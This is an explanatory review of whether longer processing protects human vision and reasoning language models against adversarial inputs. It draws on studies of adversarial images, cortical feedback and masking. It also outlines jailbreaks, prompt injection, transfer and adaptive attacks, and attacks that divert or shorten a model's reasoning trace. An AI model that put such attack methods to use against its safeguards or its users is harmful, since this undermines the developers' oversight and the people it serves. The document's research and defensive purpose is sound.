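# Does More Processing Time Make Brains and Reasoning Models Harder to Fool?

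## Fast and slow processing, and what it means to be fooled

Changes too small for a person to notice can make a computer program misidentify what a photograph shows. In the standard example, an image classifier, which assigns each picture to one category from a fixed list, correctly labels a photograph of a panda. An attacker then adds a faint pattern that shifts each pixel by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, and the classifier labels the result a gibbon.

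Many differences between people and classifiers might explain this, including the optics of the eye and the experience each has learned from. One proposed explanation is processing time. A standard classifier passes the picture through its layers once before answering. The visual cortex has connections that run backwards as well as forwards, and activity keeps circulating through them while a person looks, so later rounds of processing might correct errors from the first. Researchers have similarly suggested that language models that write out their reasoning before answering may become harder to manipulate the longer they reason. Both suggestions depend on what counts as being fooled and on what happens during the additional time.

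### Adversarial examples

The altered panda is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a system err without changing the correct answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Researchers have worked on the weakness they described for more than a decade without eliminating it, and it is still the subject of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

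Studies of human vision need a careful definition of "correct answer". If a mistake meant any answer that differs from what people say, adversarial examples for people would be impossible by definition. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) therefore took the label that people give the unaltered picture as correct, and assumed that a small alteration leaves it correct. They also point out that the alteration can be visible, so a panda under visible speckle still qualifies as long as it is plainly a panda. They then showed adversarial pictures to volunteers for a fraction of a second.

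The perturbation size, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make to any one pixel value. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, the panda's ε is about 1. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) published the panda example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and proposed a reason why such small changes are enough. Suppose that a classifier's score for "gibbon" were a weighted sum of the pixel values. An attacker who raises every value with a positive weight by ε, and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε, increases the sum by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. Each change is tiny, but n is large, about 150,000 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Random noise of the same size does much less because its effects on the sum mostly cancel. Real networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues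 argued that they behave enough like a weighted sum for small changes to add up in the same way. Earlier speculation had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

To choose the direction for each pixel, the attacker has to know how the classifier will respond. In a white-box attack, the attacker can calculate the response from the network's internal parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the parameters and can at most submit pictures and see the answers, sometimes with a confidence score. A black-box attacker can still rely on transfer, which is when an attack built against one system also works on another. The attacker alters the panda picture using a network whose parameters are available, then submits it to the target. Szegedy and colleagues found that the same altered pictures often misled networks that had a different design or had learned from different pictures.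 Transfer matters a great deal for human vision because nobody has the parameters of a brain.

Suppose the classifier's owner adds a defence, such as blurring every picture before the network processes it. The old panda picture may no longer fool the network, but an attacker who knows about the blur can look for a new pattern that survives it. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a history of defences that passed weak tests and then fell to stronger attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that defences should be judged by how they hold up against the strongest possible attacker, who knows the design and has plenty of computing power. By this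 standard, stopping only the old panda picture is very weak evidence that a defence works. The same standard applies to extra processing time if we think of it as a defence.

The leading defence for classifiers is adversarial training, which attacks a network while it is learning and teaches it the right answers to the attacked inputs. Ordinary training adjusts a network f to make its average loss L(f(x), y) small, where x is a picture, y is its correct label, and the loss is a number that grows as the answer gets worse. For each x, adversarial training searches for the permitted alteration t that makes L(f(t(x)), y) largest, then adjusts the network to reduce that loss. At each stage of training, the network is therefore given a newly altered picture of a panda that it might mistake for a gibbon, always with the label "panda".

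Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the computation the procedure needs enough to make it practical, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) argued from theory and experiment that it could make networks reliably resistant. It still requires extra computation and often makes networks less accurate on ordinary pictures. A deeper difficulty is that someone has to specify the permitted alterations beforehand. This is easy for pixels, since one can simply require that no value change by more than ε. But *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can list in advance all the ways of rewording a forbidden request, so developers train against the attacks they know and attackers find others. Extra reasoning time requires no such list, which is a large part of its appeal.

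### The visual cortex in its first 200 milliseconds

When a person looks at the panda, signals travel from the retina to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the brain, where cells respond to simple features such as edges at a particular angle. The signals then pass to V2 and V4, whose cells respond to larger and more complex combinations of features, and on to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where cells respond selectively to whole objects. Neuroscientists call this route the ventral stream. A single pass along it, with no loops, is feedforward processing, the part of human vision that most resembles a standard classifier.

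Visual signals move through the brain quickly. In their review *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions*, Wyatte, Jilk and O'Reilly (2014) put the first responses in IT at about 80 to 100 milliseconds after a picture appears, and the end of categorisation at about 150. For the earlier stages, they cite a recording of the brain's magnetic fields, which suggests that signals first appear in V1 at around 75 milliseconds and in the areas just beyond it about 15 milliseconds later. The figures for IT and the earlier areas come from different methods, so the order of events is more certain than the exact times.

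In recurrent processing, later activity feeds back into the same or earlier stages. Some of the connections responsible are lateral, linking cells within one area. Others are top-down, or feedback, connections, which carry signals from a higher area to a lower one, for example from V4 back to V2. Feedback connections are a major part of the anatomy, though published statements differ on how many there are. Elsayed and colleagues write that the visual cortex has many times more feedback than feedforward connections, while Wyatte and colleagues describe the two as nearly equal in density along the ventral stream.

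Top-down signals arrive in two waves, according to Wyatte and colleagues. As soon as an area responds, it sends signals down as well as up, and the area just below can receive them in as little as 10 milliseconds. This local feedback reaches V1 at about 100 milliseconds. It is involuntary and occurs even in animals under anaesthesia. The slower wave carries attention. It starts in the frontal and parietal regions, outside the ventral stream, and reaches the early visual areas at 150 to 170 milliseconds at the earliest, more often between 200 and 300. More viewing time can therefore allow more local feedback, more attention, or a second glance at another part of the picture, and varying only the viewing time will not separate these effects.

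Local feedback may help by filling in the missing parts of an image. Suppose bamboo hides half of the panda. The visible half produces a partial response in IT. Feedback from that response activates cells in lower areas that would normally respond to the hidden half, and their activity strengthens the response in IT until it resembles the response to a whole panda. Wyatte and colleagues propose this mechanism for pictures that are faint, ambiguous or partly covered. Its value against a deliberate attack is less obvious, because completing a pattern works well when the available parts suggest the right object, and the mechanism doesn't ensure that they do.

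To find out what feedback contributes, researchers try to stop it, usually with backward masking in human volunteers. They show a picture briefly and follow it immediately with a patterned image, the mask. The mask is needed because activity in the cortex typically persists for hundreds of milliseconds after the picture disappears. According to the modern account, the mask sends a second wave of signals up the same route. By the time higher areas return information about the panda, V1 is already responding to the mask, so the feedback meets unrelated activity and the exchange between the areas breaks down. The first explanations of masking were purely feedforward, and the idea that masks interrupt feedback is still an inference.

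A second problem with much of the evidence on human vision is that masking also reduces the information the viewer gets in the first place. *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* (Mohsenzadeh, Qin and colleagues, 2018) reports that rapid, masked viewing both leaves less time to accumulate evidence about the picture and disrupts recurrent signals. People who make more errors under a mask may therefore have lacked either feedback or information. Masking also does not make processing purely feedforward, since Mohsenzadeh and colleagues argue that local recurrent activity already has an influence during the first 100 milliseconds.

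### Reasoning traces and reasoning budgets

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. This working is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The model processes the trace as it continues writing, so a later step can build on an earlier one or correct it. OpenAI tells developers that its current models may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for one response, depending on the problem, but it does not show developers the reasoning text.

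Inference-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer one input. A model can use more of it by producing a longer trace. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) classes this as sequential, since each step depends on earlier steps, and contrasts it with parallel methods, in which a model answers the same question many times independently and the most common answer becomes the final one. The claims about reasoning time mostly concern sequential compute.

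A reasoning budget is the number of tokens that a model may, or must, spend on its trace. Developers and researchers set it in several ways, which have different effects:

- A hard cap stops the model when it has produced a given number of tokens. With OpenAI's cap, which covers the trace and the answer together, the model can run out before it has written any visible answer at all.
- An effort setting, with levels such as "low", "high" and "max", changes how much a model tends to reason without fixing an amount. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide to the company's Claude models, calls it "soft guidance", and at low effort the model may skip the trace altogether on simple questions.
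- Budget forcing, which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, developed for research, overrides the model's own stopping point. To shorten a trace, the researchers insert the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model answers with what it has. To lengthen one, they suppress that marker when the model produces it and append the word "Wait", after which the model carries on.

Commercial practice has moved towards effort settings. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes an older mode in which the developer sets a token budget, but newer Claude models reject such a budget, according to AWS's guide *Adaptive thinking*. Effort settings make experiments harder to interpret because the length of a trace partly reflects the difficulty of the input. A researcher who compares long traces with short ones may therefore be comparing hard inputs with easy ones. Budget forcing avoids this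 problem, but it produces traces that the model would not have written on its own.

### How attackers mislead a language model

With the panda, the attacker wants a wrong label. Attackers of language models more often want an action or a text that the model's specification forbids. The specification is the set of rules, given in the prompt or learned in training, for how the model should behave. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what these rules forbid. The attacker is the user, who works against the intentions of the model's designer. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and meant to divert it from its user's task. The attacker is then a third party, and the user is often the victim. Injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel,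 as text. Vassilev and colleagues also apply the term to attacks by the user, which they call "direct" prompt injection, whereas Nasr and colleagues reserve it for attempts to turn a system against its user's intent.

Researchers usually measure both kinds of attack by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended output. This rate is easy to determine when the goal is unambiguous, for example when an injected instruction is meant to make the model give a wrong answer to a sum. Success is harder to judge for jailbreaks because, as Zaremba and colleagues note, even human judges often disagree about whether a reply breaks a policy. Unlike a picture of a panda, which has one correct label, a vague rule may not have a single answer for more reasoning to converge on.

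### Opposing views of what time does

One view is that more processing time makes a system harder to fool. The first sweep through the cortex, or a reply given without reasoning, is a rough attempt, and further processing lets the system check it against the rest of the evidence or against the rules. Zaremba and colleagues, who ran the first experiments on reasoning time as a defence, hold this view of reasoning models, though they state some exceptions.

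Sceptics reply that extra time only hides the weakness. They argue that the misleading signal still enters the system and influences the answer, but slower processing outweighs it. A somewhat stronger attack, or one designed with the slower processing in mind, should therefore succeed.

A more pessimistic view, mainly about reasoning models, is that more processing time gives an attacker more to target. A longer reasoning trace has more steps, and an attacker who diverts one may also divert the steps after it. Zaremba and colleagues themselves describe attacks on the reasoning process, including one that works by getting the model to reason less.

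## The case that feedback and viewing time protect human vision

People who see an adversarial picture for a small fraction of a second make some of the same mistakes as a classifier, but they generally don't when they have time to study it. When a feedforward network misidentifies a picture that a monkey recognizes, recordings show that the monkey's cortex identifies it slightly later than usual, when feedback has had time to act. A mask that interrupts cortical processing also impairs recognition of difficult pictures more than easy ones. These findings make a reasonable case that people avoid the classifier's mistakes because their brains keep processing the picture after the first feedforward pass.

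### Adversarial pictures at a glance

Elsayed and colleagues relied on transfer to attack human vision. They searched for perturbations that fooled ten image classifiers at once. A perturbation that misleads several networks is more likely to mislead another, and they hoped it might also mislead people.

They also placed a simulated retina in front of the networks. Human vision is sharp only near the point of gaze, so a pattern that relies on fine detail near the edge of a picture could mislead a classifier without reaching a viewer's cortex. The simulated retina blurred each part of the picture roughly as much as the eye would, which limited the search to details the eye could pick up.

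At each small step of the search, the program calculated whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the networks' combined probability for the wrong class. It then changed every pixel slightly in that direction and pulled back any that differed from its starting value by more than ε. Elsayed and colleagues set ε at 32, about thirty times the value used for the panda, so the pattern was visible on the screen. Two other networks, which were not used in the search, classified 57 to 89 per cent of the pictures as the attacker intended, depending on the type of picture and the condition.

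Thirty-eight volunteers then took part. On each trial, a volunteer looked at a cross in the middle of the screen, saw a picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), and then saw the mask, ten high-contrast random patterns shown for 20 milliseconds each. The volunteer pressed one of two buttons to report what the picture had shown. Each session used one pair of classes: dogs and cats, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. People make mistakes at this speed even with ordinary photographs, which the researchers wanted because a small influence on perception is easier to detect when accuracy is below 100 per cent.

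There were four conditions:

- **Clean.** The volunteer saw the ordinary photograph. This gives the error rate that haste alone produces.
- **Adversarial.** A photograph of a cat, for example, carried a perturbation towards "dog". More errors here than in the clean condition would prove little, since any visible speckle makes a picture harder to recognise.
- **Flipped.** The researchers turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it to the cat. The picture then contained just as much speckle, of the same texture, but the pattern no longer lined up with the features that it was supposed to alter. Any extra errors in the adversarial condition must therefore come from how the pattern fits the picture. The flipped patterns changed the two test networks' answers on at most 1.5 per cent of pictures.
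- **Neither answer correct.** The volunteer saw, say, an aeroplane with a perturbation towards "dog", and still had to choose between "dog" and "cat". Every answer was wrong, so a general loss of image quality could not explain a preference for one wrong answer over the other. Here ε was 40.

People were less accurate with the adversarial pictures than with the clean or flipped ones. The gap between adversarial and flipped pictures was clear for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001, meaning a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times) and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, only 22 did worse with the adversarial pictures than with the flipped ones.

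When neither answer was correct, people would have chosen the attacker's class half the time if the perturbation favored neither answer. They chose it significantly more often in all three groups, and most often for spiders and snakes. This is the study's best evidence that the attack biases human perception toward a particular class and doesn't only make the image harder to recognize. But because the image showed neither option, it contained little to counter that bias.

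The mask probably left the volunteers with a first round of local feedback, not just feedforward vision, but cut off the later rounds and the slower signals that carry attention. Wyatte and colleagues' timings imply that a mask appearing 63 milliseconds after the picture would reach V1 nearly 40 milliseconds after the first local feedback. If the volunteers did have that first round, the experiment shows that a little feedback does not stop the attack, but it does not show whether more would.

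### Quick answers, slow answers and unlimited time

Elsayed and colleagues also divided the trials with no correct answer into thirds by response time. The bias towards the attacker's class was significant in the fast responses but not in the slow ones. This could mean that the perturbation dominates the first sweep of processing and that its influence fades as processing continues.

The result doesn't show that more time removes the bias. Everyone saw the picture for the same length of time, and the mask followed on every trial, so a slow response did not come with a longer look. The volunteers also chose when to respond, whereas a test of the effect of time would have to control it. A person may have responded at once when the perturbation worked well and the picture looked distinctly dog-like, but hesitated when it worked badly and they saw neither a dog nor a cat. Elsayed and colleagues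 favour a similar explanation, based on confidence. It also fits their finding that people tended to respond more slowly to adversarial pictures when the correct answer was available, perhaps because the real cat and the dog-like features were competing, though this slowing was significant in only two comparisons.

According to Elsayed and colleagues, people without a time limit generally saw the adversarial pictures correctly. They offer two explanations. The first is that people are fundamentally more robust than classifiers because, given time, they can use lateral and top-down connections. If so, engineers might be able to build something similar. The second is that people with unlimited time "remain highly vulnerable to adversarial examples", but examples built on feedforward networks do not transfer to them because the brain's full process differs too much from such a network. In that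 case, an attacker with a good model of the full process might still fool someone who looks carefully.

The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it provides little evidence about unlimited viewing. The only measured comparison comes from an email survey of 13 participants about one image, a spider that people had often mistaken for a snake when they saw it briefly. For the other pictures, Elsayed and colleagues rely on their own judgement and invite readers to look for themselves. They also print a picture of a cat that looks somewhat like a dog even on long inspection, but they didn't use it in the experiment and chose it because it resembled a dog to begin with. Later experiments tested the effect of unlimited viewing more directly.

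### Pictures that the cortex solves late

If feedback rescues recognition, there should be signs of it in the brain. In *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution*, Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) looked for these signs in macaques. They used 1,320 images, each containing one of ten objects, such as a bear, a chair or a plane. Many objects were partly hidden, at odd angles or against cluttered backgrounds. Two monkeys saw each image for 100 milliseconds and then indicated which of two objects it contained. AlexNet, an eight-layer feedforward classifier, did the same task.

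The researchers scored the monkeys and the network with d′, a measure of how well an observer tells two options apart, where zero means guessing. They found 266 "challenge" images, on which the monkeys beat the network by at least 1.5, and 149 "control" images, on which the two scored within 0.4 of each other. No single property, such as clutter or blur, obviously separated the two sets. People tested online took about 25 milliseconds longer to respond to the challenge images than to the control images.

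Kar and colleagues then recorded from 424 sites in IT, where cells respond to whole objects. For each 10-millisecond window of activity, they trained a simple statistical classifier to identify which object the monkey had seen. The classifier's accuracy first matched the monkey's at a median of 115 milliseconds after the picture appeared for control images and 145 milliseconds for challenge images. The extra 30 milliseconds are long enough for signals to pass through at least two more stages of the visual system.

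IT began to respond to both sets of images at practically the same moment, with a difference of less than a fifth of a millisecond, so the 30-millisecond delay does not seem to be due to the challenge images reaching IT later. Lower contrast could have slowed them, for instance, but when the researchers equalised contrast and similar properties across a subset of the images, a lag of about 24 milliseconds remained. The delay was also almost the same when the monkeys merely looked at the pictures without working on the task, so whatever happens during it appears to be automatic.

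AlexNet's internal activity explained roughly half of the early response in IT, after the researchers allowed for noise in the recordings. By 150 to 200 milliseconds, when the answers to many challenge images were emerging, it explained less than 20 per cent. Kar and colleagues infer that the later response depends on recurrent processing, which a feedforward network such as AlexNet lacks. This is plausible, but much deeper feedforward networks predicted the late responses better than AlexNet did, so timing alone does not prove that recurrent processing is responsible.

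Wehrheim and Kar describe more direct evidence from experiments in monkeys that inactivated one part of the circuit, the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain. The monkeys became worse at recognising objects, the information about objects in IT deteriorated, and the damage was greatest for the images that IT solves late. In MIT News' *Neural pathway crucial to successful rapid object recognition in primates*, Kar says feedforward models had handled these same images poorly in the earlier work. Wehrheim and Kar add that there is still no computational account of what the prefrontal area contributes.

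### Hidden objects and interrupted processing

Similar delays occur in people. In *Beyond core object recognition*, Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues (2019) recorded the magnetic fields of 15 volunteers' brains as they viewed objects for 34 milliseconds. The objects were fully visible, 60 per cent covered or 80 per cent covered. When objects were fully visible, the researchers could use the recordings to tell one from another as early as 79 milliseconds, and most accurately at 139. With 60 per cent covered, these times rose to 123 and 199. With 80 per cent covered, the researchers could no longer distinguish the objects reliably, although the volunteers still categorised them better than chance. *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* puts the delay for partly hidden objects at about 50 to 100 milliseconds across several studies.

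On half of the trials, Rajaei and colleagues showed a mask after a short blank interval. When objects were fully visible, the mask did not significantly affect the recordings or the volunteers' answers. When objects were 60 per cent covered, the mask led volunteers to make more errors, and the signal in the recordings no longer rose significantly above chance. The mask reduced the signal most between 185 and 237 milliseconds, around when the signal would otherwise have peaked.

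In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017) removed parts of objects instead of covering them, leaving only scattered fragments. Twenty-one volunteers sorted the pictures into five categories, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. They scored 80 per cent when about 35 per cent of the object was visible, and 59 per cent when only 10 per cent was. A mask severely reduced their accuracy if it appeared within 100 milliseconds of the picture appearing. With whole objects, a mask reduced accuracy only at the shortest intervals.

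Kar and colleagues found the same pattern in monkeys. When a mask appeared after 67 milliseconds, the monkeys' d′ was 0.81 lower on challenge images than on control images, but 267 milliseconds of viewing before the mask was enough to eliminate the difference.

Using these results as evidence for feedback assumes that masks interrupt it. Masks can also disrupt the feedforward sweep, but *A role for recurrent processing in object completion* (2014) notes that this happens at much shorter delays than those in its experiments on hidden objects. The loss of information under a mask is a harder problem. Whole objects supply far more information than recognition requires, so losing a little from every picture could barely affect performance on whole objects but ruin it on fragments, even if feedback played no part.

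Tang and colleagues compared the effect of the mask on individual pictures with recordings from electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients. In a separate group of volunteers, masking tended to have a larger effect on the pictures that had produced later responses in the patients, even after the researchers allowed for how difficult each picture was. The correlation was 0.37, so the delay accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in the effect of masking. That is modest, though single recordings are noisy and the two measurements came from different people. Wyatte and colleagues also review experiments that used magnetic pulses instead of masks. Pulses to V1 and V2 between 90 and 210 milliseconds after a picture appeared made people worse at judging whether it contained an animal. The first signals had already moved on to higher areas by then, so the pulses probably disrupted returning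 signals, although they may also have disrupted some slow feedforward ones.

*Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* notes that recurrent activity also contributes when objects are in plain view, not only when pictures are difficult. Mohsenzadeh and colleagues found that the less time people had with each picture in a rapid sequence, the later their brain activity separated faces from other objects most clearly: at 136 milliseconds when each picture lasted half a second, 169 when it lasted 34 milliseconds, and 197 when it lasted 17. A short, masked presentation may make the brain rely more on feedback while also making it harder for feedback to help.

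Researchers disagree somewhat about which connections matter. Rajaei and colleagues think the brain recognizes their hidden objects mostly through local loops within the visual areas, because long-range signals from the frontal areas mostly arrive too late. The prefrontal experiments in monkeys suggest a larger role for distant areas. The two views may be compatible, since Rajaei and colleagues allow that long-range feedback could matter more for objects on natural backgrounds, which many of the images in the monkey experiments had.

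### How a loop can complete a picture

Tang and colleagues also built a model that shows how repeated processing could recover an object from fragments. They first confirmed that AlexNet, which they had fitted to whole objects, fell well below human accuracy once less than 40 per cent of an object was visible. Then they added connections among the 4,096 units of one layer near the top of the network, so that the layer's activity at each step depended on its activity at the step before:

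h(t) = f(W h(t − 1))

Here h(t) is the list of the units' activities at step t, W holds the strengths of the connections between them, and f keeps each activity within fixed limits. The researchers chose W so that the activity pattern for each whole object was an attractor, which means that the layer stays in that pattern once it is there and moves towards it from nearby patterns. A few fragments of a chair first put the layer into an ambiguous state, close to the states that fragments of other objects produce. The activity then drifts over many steps towards the pattern for a whole chair.

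The model recognised 57 per cent of the partial objects, significantly more than the same network without the loop, though it had not seen any partial objects beforehand. It also reproduced the effect of masking. When the researchers replaced the picture with the mask after only two steps, accuracy was 37 per cent, compared with 58 per cent when they waited 256 steps. Tang and colleagues claim only that the feedforward networks they tried did not recognise partial objects, not that no feedforward network could.

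### Hard pictures are not attacks

The physiology is good evidence that feedback helps with difficult pictures, but it doesn't show that feedback defeats attacks, because nobody designed these pictures to deceive. Tang and colleagues chose the visible fragments at random. A random selection removes evidence for "chair" but doesn't particularly tend to add evidence for "fruit". An attacker searches through a vast number of possible changes for one that adds such evidence.

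The difference matters in the attractor model because its loop moves the activity towards a nearby stored pattern. This works for fragments of a chair because the visible parts usually leave the layer closer to "chair" than to anything else. If an attacker found a perturbation that started the layer closer to "fruit", the same loop would move it towards "fruit", and more steps would make the error more complete. Tang and colleagues did not test their model in this way, and feedback in the brain may do more than complete patterns. For example, it might compare a first guess with the details in the picture and reject the guess if they disagree, but experiments on occlusion don't show whether it does.

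The challenge images are a slightly closer match, since Kar and colleagues selected images that AlexNet got wrong. But picking 266 failures from 1,320 existing images is a very weak attack compared with a search over every pixel. An attacker trying to fool the monkeys would also have looked for images that the monkeys, rather than AlexNet, got wrong.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, directed an attack at a monkey's cortex. They built a network that predicted the responses of 21 recording sites in IT, computed perturbations predicted to change those responses as much as possible, and showed the monkey each perturbed image for 100 milliseconds. They repeated the procedure over six days, using each day's recordings to improve the network.

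They measured a perturbation's size as the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Turning a single pixel from black to white counts as 1.73. A perturbation of size 1, spread over the picture, was almost invisible, and people who tried to detect it were right 51 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Even so, perturbations this small changed responses in IT. The sites were about ten times less sensitive than the corresponding units of a standard classifier, but slightly more sensitive than those of adversarially trained networks. The true sensitivity may well be higher, because the attack relied on an imperfect model of the monkey.

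At size 10, the attack could alter a picture from the category a site responded to least so that the site fired at 310 spikes a second, compared with 216 for the category it responded to most. Guo and colleagues calculate that the perturbations in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment had a size of about 49. They argue that changes that large can fool people by pasting in part of another object, without a model of the brain. The errors in the brief-viewing experiment are therefore weaker evidence that people share the panda classifier's sensitivity to tiny changes.

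Guo and colleagues counted spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after each picture appeared. By then IT had typically solved both the control images (by 115 milliseconds) and the challenge images (by 145 milliseconds). So feedback during this period did not stop small, targeted changes from altering the responses of individual sites. They call it an apparent paradox that primate vision seems so robust when its components are so sensitive. They suggest that recognition may be less robust than people believe, or that some unknown mechanism corrects the errors, either across the population of IT cells or in a later area.

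Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that there is no paradox, because a system can be robust even if its single units are not, and vice versa. If the brain represents "dog" by a pattern across many cells, an attack that changes the response of one site may leave the pattern largely intact. Lonnqvist and colleagues assume that the monkey was not fooled, which is reasonable but untested, since Guo and colleagues recorded cells and did not test what the monkey saw. Their reply answers the claim that fragile cells imply fragile perception, but it does not specifically support feedback, because a representation spread over many cells could provide the same protection in a single sweep, without feedback.

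The recordings mostly cover the first quarter of a second, but someone with no time limit can look for many seconds, move their eyes and attend to one part of the picture after another. These slower processes might protect against attacks even if feedback within 200 milliseconds did not.

Guo and colleagues propose repeating their procedure with behaviour as the target, so that the search improves from day to day at changing what an observer reports. This experiment could test whether longer viewing protects vision if the researchers also searched for a new attack at each of several fixed viewing times. If feedback protects against attacks, the perturbation needed to fool the observer should grow with viewing time, even though each attack is adapted to the time allowed.

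## The case that longer viewing hides the weakness without removing it

An attack can influence people who have unlimited time to look, even when they still recognise the object. The influence is small and appears mainly when people compare two versions of the same picture. Sceptics conclude that longer viewing lets the rest of the picture outweigh the attacker's pattern but leaves the viewer sensitive to that pattern. They also suggest that people resist these attacks simply because attackers designed the patterns for artificial networks, and that a pattern designed for a brain might work much better.

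### Two versions of the same picture

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested unlimited viewing in three online experiments with 389, 396 and 389 participants. They call these Experiments 2 to 4 because they count the brief-viewing study, which several of them had worked on, as Experiment 1. On each trial, a participant saw two altered versions of one photograph and chose the one that looked more like a named class, such as "cat". Both versions stayed on the screen until the participant answered, and no mask followed.

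This design removes the information that normally keeps people from being fooled. Someone who sees a single altered photograph of an omelette will call it an omelette because most of the picture says so. When both pictures show the same omelette, the omelette gives no reason to choose one over the other, so any consistent preference must come from the difference between the two patterns. The study used ε values of 2, 4, 8 and 16, all smaller than the 32 used in the brief-viewing study. Participants used their own screens at unknown distances, so the researchers searched for patterns that would still have an effect when rotated, resized or shifted.

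Each experiment paired the pictures differently:

- **Experiment 2: towards the class or away from it.** The photograph shows a cat. One pattern raises the networks' confidence in "cat" and the other lowers it. "Which is more cat-like?" is then a natural question, but one pattern might simply sharpen the picture while the other blurs it.
- **Experiment 3: a pattern or its mirror image.** The photograph shows something other than a cat. One version carries a pattern towards "cat", and the other carries the same pattern flipped left to right, which matches it in size and texture, as the upside-down patterns did in the brief-viewing study. The unflipped pattern did make pictures look more distorted, but a control experiment indicated that people were not choosing on that basis.
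- **Experiment 4: two different targets.** One version of the omelette carries a pattern towards "cat" and the other a pattern towards "truck". Participants choose the more cat-like picture in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like picture in others. Someone who always picked the more distorted picture would give the same answer to both questions and score no better than chance. The drawback is that the question is odd, and people may interpret it in different ways.

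In all three experiments, people's choices matched the networks' predictions more often than chance for every class tested. The preference for the predicted picture grew with ε and was statistically reliable even at an ε of 2. Averaged over the four values of ε, it was about 3 to 5 percentage points above chance in Experiment 2 and 5 to 7 points above in Experiments 3 and 4.

At that size, 52 per cent of human choices in Experiment 4 followed the perturbation. The researchers gave the same kind of choice to a network they had not used to design the perturbations, and 85.3 per cent of its choices followed the perturbation. People behaved as if they followed the perturbation on four trials out of 100 and guessed on the rest, while the network behaved as if it followed the perturbation on about 71. Inattentive participants would pull the human figure towards 50 per cent, but Veerabadran and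 colleagues consider this a minor factor.

The researchers told participants to use their own perceptual judgement, but also that their answers would be compared with a machine's. Some participants may have tried to guess what a machine would say, which could have inflated the human figure.

### Noticing a pattern and misnaming an object

A person can favour the attacker's class and still name the object correctly. Let s be the evidence that the photograph gives for "omelette" over "cat", and let a be the evidence that the pattern adds for "cat". A person naming a single picture will say "omelette" as long as s is larger than a. In the paired task, s cancels out because it is the same for both pictures, so the choice depends only on how much a differs between them. If s is 100 and a is 1, the person will name the picture correctly almost every time but still slightly favour the attacker's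 class in the paired task. In a standard network under attack, a is larger than s.

It is therefore worth separating three claims about what an attack does to someone who looks for a long time:

- The attacker's signal still reaches perception.
- The signal changes a relative judgement, such as which of two pictures is more cat-like.
- The signal changes what the person says the object is.

Experiments 2 to 4 support the claims about perception and relative judgement. People could have favoured the predicted picture only if they had picked up some information from the pattern, and longer viewing would not average that information away, because the pattern stays in the picture. The same study provides evidence against a general effect on naming, since participants made relatively few errors when they classified single attacked pictures, even at an ε of 16. Google DeepMind (2024), where some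 of the researchers worked, also says that people still see the original class clearly.

One result might show an effect on naming. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog part of the brief-viewing experiment with 50 new participants and no time limit. People chose the wrong animal on 13.5 per cent of the adversarial pictures and 8.9 per cent of the pictures with the pattern turned upside down. The gap of 4.6 percentage points is within the range of 4 to 9 points that they estimate for the brief, masked display. The comparison is loose because the brief-display estimate covers three pairs of classes and different volunteers, but it gives no sign that unlimited time removed the effect.

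Veerabadran and colleagues interpret this result cautiously. An adversarial pattern aligns with the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, so it may cover the cat's ears, for example, while the upside-down version covers something less useful. People would then make more errors because they can't see the ears, and more processing couldn't recover what the pattern hid. The researchers accept that hidden features may also explain part of the original effect under brief viewing. They can't explain Experiment 4, where people gave systematically different answers about the same two pictures depending on the question.

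Sensitivity to the pattern also may not be a weakness. If a pattern contains faint cat-like edges, they are a real but tiny reason to call that picture the more cat-like of the two, and a perfectly reliable observer would use them. To show that time only hides a weakness, sceptics need to show that an attacker could raise a above s for a person who looks carefully, without changing what the picture shows. Small preferences in a paired task don't show this. Existing patterns have failed to change what people call an object, but that doesn't rule this out, because the patterns may have been poorly designed for people.

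### Patterns designed for another system

An attack can fail because the target corrects the error, or because the pattern contained little that could mislead that target. Elsayed and colleagues raised the second possibility for patterns built on networks without feedback. If that is the reason, people's resistance under long viewing reflects a mismatch between the attacker's model and the brain, and is little evidence about whether the brain has a defence.

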